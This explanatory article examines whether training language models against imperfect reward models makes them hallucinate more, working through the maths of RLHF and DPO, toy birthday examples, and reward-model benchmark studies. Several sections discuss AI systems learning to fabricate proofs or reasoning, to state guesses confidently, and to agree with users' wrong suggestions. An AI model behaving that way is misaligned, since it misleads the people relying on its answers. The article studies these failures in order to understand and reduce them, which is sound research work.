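# Does optimising a language model against an imperfect reward model make it hallucinate more?

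## Reward models, policies and hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. It writes by sampling one piece after another. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are first trained to predict text, then trained further to act as assistants. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring function grades them, and the training procedure raises the probability of answers that score well. For open-ended requests, the scoring function is often a second neural network, called the reward model, which developers train on human judgements about which of two answers is better.

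Chat models also hallucinate, meaning roughly that they state falsehoods fluently and as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A reward model that imitates human preferences may have no more information about that birthday than the raters had, so training against its scores might make such inventions more common. Researchers disagree about whether it does. Some argue that the reward model cannot detect falsehoods, others that it favours confident ones, and others that even an error-free grader encourages guessing if it gives no credit for "I don't know". A fourth group attributes hallucination to earlier stages of training and argues that reinforcement learning reduces it.

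### From text predictor to assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows what the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" yields before and after the process.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the network processes a very large body of text and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that each actual next token (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable. The resulting model continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continued Lambert's prompt with the correct name, "George W. Bush", followed by what resembles scraped web text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a convention on plant varieties and the calendar of 2009.

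Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, from which it picks up the question-and-answer format. A demonstration for the example might read "George W. Bush was president in 2006." At this stage the model only learns to imitate, and no answer in the data is marked as bad.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies that missing signal. Raters compare answers, developers train a reward model on the comparisons, and the reward model then scores each complete answer the language model writes. Researchers call the language model in this setting the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reference model is the same model before reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the Llama base with a broadly similar pipeline, answered Lambert's prompt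 in two sentences, saying that Bush was president in 2006 and served two terms, from January 20, 2001, to January 20, 2009.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one out of ten. Suppose a rater compares Tülu's answer with an invented one that differs only in saying Bush's second term ended on January 20, 2008. If the rater notices the wrong date and picks Tülu's answer, the data set gains one entry, consisting of the prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l.

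The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Training the reward model means finding parameters under which the raters' actual choices are probable, and developers do this by minimising the average of

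−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all the pairs. A winner two points ahead contributes a loss of 0.13. A winner two points behind contributes 2.13, and the correction to the parameters is correspondingly larger.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding the same amount to a reward model's scores for all answers to a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, and no score level means "true" or even "acceptable". When both answers in a pair are false and the rater must still choose, the reward model learns to score one falsehood above the other.

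### Training the policy

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, averaged over prompts x and over answers y that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty, which is the weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, and is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving, and so means stronger optimisation. For example, if training has raised the probability of an answer from 1% to 10%, the logarithm is 2.3, and the penalty on that answer is 1.15 points of reward at β = 0.5 but only 0.23 points at β = 0.1.

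Developers include the KL penalty because they do not fully trust the reward. Raters compared a limited sample of answers, and the reward model extrapolates to all others. Zhao describes the penalty as keeping the policy near the region that the comparisons cover. The objective has an exact solution, which the theoretical arguments about hallucination start from, but nobody can compute it by listing all possible answers. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, scores them and updates the policy in small steps.

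Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the exact solution to do without a separate reward model. For any policy one can work out the reward under which that policy would be optimal. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, this reward is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). In the Bradley–Terry formula the prompt term cancels, because both answers share it, and what remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

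−log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))])

Minimising the DPO loss raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Flawed preferences are as harmful here as in RLHF, because if raters preferred a false answer, DPO directly raises its odds over the rejected one. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF keeps scoring new answers from the policy as it moves away from the answers the raters saw.

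Some rewards don't use preferences. For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, a program can compare the final answer with a stored one, or run a set of tests, and return 1 or 0. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Lambert lists as the newest of the main post-training methods, alongside supervised and preference fine-tuning. Unlike a learned reward model, which may well reward length or a confident tone, a checker gives no bonus for either. But it can miss errors in parts of the answer it doesn't check. A program that searches the answer to Lambert's prompt for "George W. Bush" gives full marks to both Tülu's answer and the rival answer with the wrong date. In mathematics, the usual version is an outcome-only reward, which checks the final answer but not the steps leading to it.

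### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the given source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and to summarisation, where it meant anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Chat models often answer without any document, and the meaning spread to include false claims about the world. A reply can be unsupported by its source and still be true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, which is true but contradicts the passage.

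Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the input (intrinsic hallucination) or with the training data (extrinsic hallucination). They treat factual correctness as a separate matter. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games, its answer is false but is not a hallucination by their criterion. The broader definition includes this case because the user still receives a false statement as fact. The difference matters when comparing benchmark results, because scores can change under one definition and stay the same under the other.

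An answer that asserts nothing, such as "I don't know", is an abstention. It is not a hallucination under the broad definition, though much of the literature is vague about this. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

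Liu and colleagues would also exclude "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. They reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world. Taken strictly, this definition would rule out much of what a bad reward could cause. Their formal test is broader, however. It covers any answer containing a claim that is false in the world against which the answer is judged, regardless of what produced the claim, so it includes a wrong birthday given as a bluff.

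Researchers also disagree about whether faulty deductions count as hallucinations. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes them, defining a "reasoning hallucination" as output that looks logically sound but contains a wrong deduction or an unjustified step. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) likewise classes logical inconsistency as unfaithful output. Bang and colleagues have no category for invalid inferences as such. Some cases are borderline. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". They class this as a contradiction of the prompt, but it could also be called a failure to count. The broad definition settles part of the dispute, since a step asserting that 17 × 3 = 41 is a false statement and therefore counts. An invalid inference from true premises to a true conclusion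 contains no false statement, so it counts only under the usage that includes faulty deductions.

### How a reward can be wrong

A reward can be imperfect in ways that push the policy in different directions, or hardly push it at all.

A reward model can rank two answers correctly but barely distinguish between them. Suppose it gives Tülu's answer 3.1 and the answer with the wrong date 3.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap gives Tülu's answer only a 52% chance of being preferred. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model's quality, overlooks such near-ties because it counts the share of pairs ranked in the right order and ignores the distance between scores. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores barely vary across the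 answers the policy is likely to write. Their lower bound on the training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. The theorem concerns the overall variance of the scores. A reward model's scores could also vary widely with style and politeness but barely differ between the true and the false date, in which case training would be fast but would put very little pressure on the policy to get the date right.

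A ranking error is worse because every further step of training on the misranked pair favours the false answer. In such an error, the reward model scores a false answer above a true one or above a warranted abstention. An example is scoring an invented "15-06" for Kalai's birthday above "I don't know".

The third fault is an incomplete reward, which leaves out something that matters, such as truth, sound reasoning or credit for abstention. Accuracy figures don't reveal this fault because evaluators compute them against the same kind of preference labels. If raters never looked up the dates, a reward model can reproduce their choices perfectly and contain no information about dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the birthday paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of gap in evaluations, most of which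 give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer.

These faults overlap. The program that looks only for Bush's name omits the dates, so it produces an exact tie. Distinguishing the faults still helps because their remedies differ. More comparisons between true and false answers could widen a near-tie, a ranking error needs better labels, and an omission needs a new term in the reward.

### More likely than what?

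Whether optimising against an imperfect reward model makes a language model hallucinate more can depend on the baseline. In an invented example, a model gives false answers to 40 of 100 factual questions after pretraining, 30 after supervised fine-tuning and 25 after RLHF. With a reward that tracked truth better, the same RLHF run would have ended at 15. RLHF therefore reduced hallucination relative to both earlier stages, even though the imperfection of the reward caused ten false answers.

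Comparing the final model with the pretrained model measures the effect of all the later training, including the training on demonstrations. The comparison is also awkward to carry out because, as Llama's rambling continuation suggests, someone has to decide which part of the pretrained model's output is the answer. The fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning is a better baseline for measuring the effect of that stage. Even if false answers fall relative to that baseline, the imperfect reward may have prevented a larger fall. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers have to repeat the training with the same starting model, prompts and β but a better reward, such as a factuality reward, which scores whether the claims in an answer are true.

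Kalai and colleagues name RLHF among the effective mitigations for hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of models trained to reason at length, reports growing evidence that such models hallucinate more. It also reports a debate about whether this holds for models that have gone through a complete post-training pipeline. Both claims could be right, since the starting models and the rewards differ, and the baselines may differ too.

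Abstentions complicate these comparisons. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives 75 right answers and 25 false ones before training, then 25 right answers, 25 false ones and 50 abstentions afterwards. Its hallucination rate per question is still 25%, but its rate per attempted answer has doubled from 25% to 50%.

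## The view that reward models cannot see the truth

A reward model that scores true and false dates alike may still score every date above "I don't know". Training against it then makes the policy name dates more often without making them more accurate. This can happen even if the reward model doesn't systematically score falsehoods above truths, though some researchers argue that real reward models do.

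### The optimal policy

For a single prompt x, the RLHF objective (expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model) has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and put the result into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel and leave

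β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy π appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Z(x) cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

Training therefore multiplies the reference model's odds between two answers by a factor that depends on the gap between their scores. A lead of 0.1 multiplies the higher-scoring answer's odds by 1.2 at β = 0.5 and by 7.4 at β = 0.05. If a true and a false answer have equal scores, training leaves the odds between them unchanged at every β, but it can still greatly change the odds between either of them and an abstention.

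DPO aims for the same kind of optimum, using the reward that best fits its preference pairs. Real training runs only approximate that optimum, but it shows which way a given reward pushes the model.

### A birthday question

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a little-known researcher, and the reference model gives the true date 10% of the time, gives a false date 40% of the time, and abstains the other 50%. Suppose also that the reward model scores any date 1 and an abstention 0.

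At β = 0.5, a score of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², or 7.39. The true date gets a weight of 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.74, the false dates together get 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, and abstention stays at 0.5. Dividing each weight by their sum, 4.19, gives 18%, 70% and 12%. False dates rise from 40% to 70% of all replies under a reward that gives them the same score as the true date. Among the dates the model names, 80% are false both before and after training.

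The table shows what other scores do to the same reference model.

| Score of true date | Score of false dates | Score of abstention | β | True date | False dates | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 18% | 70% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 20% | 66% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 15% | 73% | 12% |
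| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 11% | 37% | 51% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 30% | 16% | 54% |

Scoring the true date slightly above the false ones hardly helps at β = 0.5, because the false dates' lead over abstention is nine times as large. At β = 0.05, the same small lead is enough to bring false dates below their original 40%. If the false dates score slightly higher instead, stronger optimisation makes the model give false dates almost every time. Raising the score of abstention to 0.95, between the scores of the true and false dates, reduces false dates at both values of β.

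Whether false dates become more or less likely thus depends on where their score ranks among the three. As β falls, an answer gains probability while its score is above the policy's average and loses probability once its score is below it. False dates therefore always lose probability if they score lowest and always gain it if they score highest. If they score in the middle, they can gain at first and lose later. For example, when the true date scores 1, false dates 0.9 and abstention 0, the reference model's average score is 0.46, so false dates gain at first. Their probability rises from 40% in the reference model to a peak of about 71% near β = 0.26, and falls below 40% only once β is under about 0.056. A developer who stopped lowering β before that point would have a model that hallucinates more than the reference model, even though the true date has the highest score.

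One way to rank false answers last is to penalise any answer that contains incorrect information, but not correct answers or abstentions, as *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) does. If the true date and abstention each scored 1 and false dates scored 0, false dates in the example would fall to 8% at β = 0.5.

The example also shows that an exact tie does limited damage. A reward that does not depend on truth can only convert abstentions into answers, and those answers will be as accurate as the ones the reference model already gives. If the reference model had abstained on 5% of such questions instead of 50%, with the same four false dates for every true one, false dates could have risen only from 76% to 80%. The argument is therefore strongest for models that often abstain before reinforcement learning.

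Longer answers leave more room for false claims, because leaving out a detail is a kind of partial abstention. Suppose a model writes short biographies in which each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. A biography with five claims has a 59% chance of containing no error, and one with ten claims has a 35% chance. If the reward favours detail whether or not it is true, and the model goes from five claims to ten, the expected number of false claims doubles although the accuracy per claim stays the same. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the longer answer is preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and that reward models amplify this mild imbalance.

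### Ties and abrupt changes

There is always exactly one optimal policy with a KL penalty, but without the penalty, a tie between answers makes many policies equally good. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the consequences.

Xu treats writing as a series of choices in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each token's value is the total reward the model can expect if it chooses that token and continues optimally. These values are continuous in the reward, since changing each reward by at most ε changes each value by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Xu proves that the optimal policy is also continuous in the reward if every state has a single best token, both under the reward in question and under all rewards close to it.

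Continuity fails where two tokens tie for best. The proof adds a small ε to the value of one of them and derives a reward function that would produce the new values. That reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), yet however small ε is, the favoured token is now the only optimal one, and a policy that used to choose the other has to switch. If a policy had spread its choices evenly over m tied tokens, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves at once. In the birthday question, if each of the 366 possible dates is a single action and all have the same reward, a tiny bonus for any one date, right or wrong, moves 99.7% of the probability to it.

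Another of Xu's propositions concerns incomplete rewards, where the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. The trained policy is strictly suboptimal for the true reward if it sometimes reaches a state where some action is optimal under the training reward and would also earn more of the missing part than the policy earns on average. Xu uses this to explain why models ignore formatting instructions when following them isn't rewarded, and why they give invented reasoning for final answers that are correct. Rewards built for factuality can also be incomplete. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes one under which true but irrelevant filler earns as much as a claim that addresses the question.

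If the reward leaves out truth and scores all dates equally, any policy that sometimes names a false date meets Xu's conditions. But the proposition then nearly restates its premise. It shows that such a reward permits fabrication, but not that training will select fabrication, or how often.

Xu mentions hallucination only when discussing a remedy, entropy regularisation, and not in the theorems. The remedy adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. The optimal policy then gives each token a probability proportional to exp(value/α). Xu proves that a change of at most δ in the rewards can now move at most δ/(2α(1 − γ)) of the probability in any state, so the abrupt jumps disappear. The drawback is randomness, because tokens with lower values keep some probability. Xu writes that this randomness is "not a direct cause" of hallucination but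 may leave fabricated content with a non-trivial probability if its value is nearly optimal. Xu offers neither a theorem nor an experiment for this, so the link from *The Policy Cliff* to hallucination is an inference.

A KL penalty similarly smooths the policy, so that it changes gradually with the scores, though more sharply as β shrinks. In the birthday example, lowering the false dates' score from 1 to 0.9 reduces their share by four percentage points at β = 0.5 and by 45 at β = 0.05. Among answers with tied scores, the KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds, which are four false dates to one true date in the example. An entropy bonus instead pulls towards an even spread, which would make 365 of every 366 named dates false.

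In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general requests. Slightly modifying the safety reward model, with the training data unchanged, shifted results considerably across safety and values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. These results support the claim that policies are sensitive to their rewards, but the benchmarks did not cover factual accuracy.

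Xu also cites a study by Fu and colleagues of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning. Training Qwen2.5-7B raised its share of correct answers from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of replies that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu attributes the fall to an incomplete reward. Giving equally correct replies the same reward, whether or not they meet the constraints, would not by itself cause this fall at the KL-penalised optimum, because the odds of one reply relative to the other would not change. Either replies that ignored the constraints were more likely to be correct, or training did not reach the optimum.

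Such departures could arise because algorithms such as PPO learn from limited samples. If the true date has a probability of 10% and the policy writes eight answers, there is a 43% chance that none of them contains it. When that happens, the update reinforces the false dates that were sampled, and the true date becomes less likely even though it would have received the same reward. The sample can also happen to over-represent the true date, so sampling by itself need not push the policy towards falsehood.

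### Why fabrication might earn more than honesty

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They say a reward compresses everything people want from an answer into one number, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument, can get the same score. They add that optimisation then moves towards fabrication because it is easier to produce.

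That last step needs support, because the RLHF objective contains no term for the effort behind an answer. If a valid and a fabricated proof get the same score, the optimal policy leaves the odds between them as they were before training. The claim is more convincing for ways of working than for finished answers. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard proof succeeds 30% of the time and otherwise ends in an admission of failure, which scores 0. A fabricated proof always looks finished. If the grader can't distinguish valid proofs from fabricated ones and gives both 1, honest attempts average 0.3 and fabrication averages 1. The harm comes from the low score for admitting failure, as in the birthday example, rather than from the tie between finished proofs itself.

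### How well reward models separate true from false

The argument so far assumes that reward models give true and false answers the same or nearly the same score. Researchers test this by giving reward models pairs of answers that differ in a fact and counting how often the true one scores higher.

In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the statement false, but the score fell only to 4.47. A longer version of the false statement scored 4.66. Optimising against these scores at β = 0.05 would multiply the odds of the correct statement over the short false one by 1.2, and the odds of the longer false statement over the correct one by 37.

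For the chat section of its benchmark, which tests factual errors, the same team had GPT-4o answer questions about the world and then used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert errors. Human annotators checked that the original answers were correct and the altered ones contained errors. Each answer came in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In "Hard" comparisons the false answer has the more elaborate style, and in "Normal" ones the styles match. Guessing would score 50%. The four reward models with the best overall results scored between 69.5% and 71.3% on chat. The overall leader, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 70.1% across chat, mathematics, code and safety, but only 46.6% on Hard comparisons.

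Newer reward models do much better. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues reproduce results for the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose developers drew on a pool of 40 million preference pairs. The best model in the series scored 93.5% on Hard comparisons and 96.0% overall. An earlier Skywork model built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 49.3% and 64.7%. Reward models of this size are therefore not inherently insensitive to subtle errors, and better data can remove much of that insensitivity. However, these scores are averages across all four domains, and only the chat domain tests factual errors.

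The same paper shows how much a reward model's accuracy depends on its training data. Its baseline, built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on an older Skywork dataset, scored 70.8% on Normal chat comparisons in one run, so it did detect many factual errors when the styles matched. On Hard chat comparisons, where the false answer is more elaborate, it scored 30.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the baseline tended to prefer the elaborate falsehood. Reweighting the same training pairs to reduce the influence of style raised the Hard score to 55.0%.

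*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of factual judgement. Its factuality part has 475 prompts from real users, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Some of the inaccurate answers are ordinary model errors, and others come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes. Among the 21 leading models listed in the paper, the lowest factuality score was 67.4%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a judge. The highest was 87.2%, for LMUnit, a judge model built on Qwen2.5 72B, which still preferred an inaccurate answer on about one prompt in eight. The best conventional reward model, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 84.6%.

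Some of those failures may be faults in the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from the factuality part and found that about half were real mislabels, in which the supposedly correct answer was a vague refusal, contained a fabrication or broke the requested format. In one, a user asks for a description of a "frozen Venusian planet". The answer marked correct mostly states that Venus isn't frozen, while a rejected answer describes an icy Venus as requested. Because these 20 items were already suspect, the mislabelling rate for the whole set is probably lower.

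The labels could also make reward models look better than they are. Malik and colleagues had two language models judge each answer's accuracy and kept only the answers on which both agreed, with spot checks by people. A falsehood that neither model could recognise would tend to drop out or receive the wrong label. The benchmark therefore mostly measures how well reward models detect errors that a well-informed model can catch, and provides little evidence about obscure facts such as the birthdays of little-known researchers.

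Reward models that grade mathematical solutions show a different kind of insensitivity. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the reward models' input, and the scores changed less than when they removed parts of the solution. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Its choices were right 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, averaged over four benchmarks. The solver alone achieved 64.4%, so the reward model added little in either case, and there was not much accuracy to lose. The reward models did use the question when they had it, since changing its numbers altered the scores substantially. They appear to score solutions on consistency, so a coherent fabrication could score well.

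Human graders are also unreliable judges of correctness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each answer from 0 to 4. Correctness ratings differed by at least two points for 42% of answers, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. Such disagreement can create ties directly, because when raters split evenly over two answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest if the reward model gives both the same score.

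### What the grader does not know

Better reward models may therefore recognise most errors that an informed reader could catch, but graders can't recognise errors about facts they don't have. *Paper close reading*, a LessWrong post from April 2026 on the abstract and introduction of the birthday paper by Kalai and colleagues, raises this concern. The post first explains hallucination by pretraining, where text about a person's birthday usually continues with a date and hardly ever with "I don't know". It then argues that the human graders and reward models used in later training "are not omniscient", so plausible false facts can fool them. When this happens, training reinforces those facts over an admission of ignorance. The post makes an exception for questions on which developers expect the graders to know the answer.

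Kalai and colleagues focus on models that guess when uncertain. The post distinguishes this from cases where the model knows or could know the right answer, but training discourages that answer because the grader doesn't know it or is mistaken. According to the post, the paper probably doesn't distinguish between what the model doesn't know and what the grader doesn't know, but the post leaves open whether this matters.

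A grader that cannot tell true answers from false ones does most harm when the reference model's own answers are mostly false, as the birthday example shows. Suppose the reference model instead gives the true date 45% of the time and a false one 5%, and still abstains 50% of the time. Optimising it at β = 0.5 against a grader that scores every date 1 and abstention 0 then produces 79% true dates and 9% false ones. Correct answers rise by 34 percentage points and false ones by about four. With the original reference model, the same grader adds eight points of correct answers and 30 of false ones.

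A grader that is mistaken, not just ignorant, can make even a knowledgeable model worse through its ranking errors. The result is a hallucination under the broad definition, but the post suggests that Kalai and colleagues might not call it one, because the model would in some sense know that its answer was wrong. A grader with the correct date avoids this problem, but it can still encourage guessing if it gives wrong dates and abstentions the same score.

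The post also reports results of the birthday test on newer models, which are hard to explain by graders' ignorance alone. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's current chat model invented a date three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the prompt explicitly offered that option. The graders behind Claude and GPT presumably knew no more about Kalai's birthday than DeepSeek's did. More likely, the developers scored abstentions differently, or the models already differed before reinforcement learning.

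## The view that reward models prefer confident falsehoods

Some researchers claim not only that reward models lack facts, but that they consistently give higher scores to assertive wording, high stated confidence and agreement with the user. They therefore often score a confident falsehood above a truth or an honest expression of doubt. A grader that only lacked facts would make errors in no particular direction. A policy can exploit a consistent bias more easily, because the same change in style earns extra reward on every prompt. The optimal policy also follows a ranking error more closely as β falls, so stronger optimisation would make the damage worse.

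### What raters reward

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters favour answers that look helpful and complete, and mark down answers that refuse or admit uncertainty. The reward model then passes this preference for confident assertion on to the policy. One result, according to the paper, is code with correct syntax but invented function calls. The paper does not measure this process. To support its claim that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, it cites a 2020 study of summarisation, where the writer has the source text and seldom needs to say "I don't know".

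Earlier experiments tested parts of this path. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied how assertive answers were and found that assertiveness distorted annotators' judgement of how many factual errors the answers contained. Raters cannot penalise errors they miss, and Wen and colleagues later reported that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues) found that both people and preference-trained reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues) found that the human choices used for preference training were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models favoured high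 ratings whether or not the answer was good.

These studies from 2023 and 2024 show that the biases existed then. Developers have since rebuilt their preference data, so newer reward models need their own tests.

### Hedged truths against plain falsehoods

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same biases in five reward models. Four are recent, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model. The questions came from PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers; MMLU, a set of exam questions; BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks; and a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

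To test hedging, they wrote each answer in two forms, "The answer is …" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a competent reward model should score the plain correct answer highest, then the hedged correct answer, then the hedged wrong answer, and the plain wrong answer lowest. With that order, hedging is worthwhile when the answer is likely enough to be wrong. For example, if a hedge loses one point on a correct answer and gains one on a wrong answer, it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being correct is below 50%. If a hedge loses points on wrong answers too, it always lowers the expected reward, however uncertain the model is, and a policy trained on that reward will stop hedging. Its guesses may stay the same, but it will state the wrong ones as fact, which makes them hallucinations.

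Most of the reward models penalised hedges on wrong answers too. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the hedged form of a wrong answer in only 0.7% of pairs on the mathematics questions, 2.4% on MMLU, 8.3% on PlausibleQA and 10.0% on BigBench. Averaged over the four collections, it scored a plain correct answer above a plain wrong one in about 73% of pairs. When the correct answer was hedged, this figure fell to about 46%, so the model scored the plain wrong answer higher more often than not. Across all five reward models, hedging the correct answer lowered the figure by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

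The average combines subjects with different results. A hedged answer to a school arithmetic problem is odd and may deserve a low score. On PlausibleQA, whose questions are closer to those on which chat models fabricate, the three larger recent models still scored the hedged true answer above the plain false one in 63% to 78% of pairs. One of them, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, also scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong answers in 63% of pairs there. The test used a single stock phrase as its hedge, and reward models may score more specific doubts, such as "the sources disagree about the year", differently.

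Much of the penalty lay along a single direction in the reward models' internal activations. Fein and colleagues found this direction by taking the difference between the average activations for hedged and plain answers. When they removed the part of each activation that lay along it, the average penalty for hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the reward model. Mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% both before and after the change, so a developer who chose a reward model by its score on that benchmark would not be able to notice the bias.

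### Agreement and stated confidence

The agreement test gives better evidence about the cause of the errors because it rules out simple ignorance. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which the reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. When they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the reward models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. With a correct suggestion, agreement ranged from 60% for the DeBERTa model to nearly 100% for the Allen Institute's. The DeBERTa model thus agreed with users about equally often whether they were right or wrong. Here, removing a single direction could not lower agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

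To test how the reward model treated stated confidence, the team labelled the answers "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and recorded which label it preferred. They then measured how strongly that preference correlated with whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward model favoured high confidence exactly where it was justified, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

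| Reward model | Points lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Correlation of preferred confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 | 63% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 43% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 24% | 0.18 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 58% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 31% | 0.35 |

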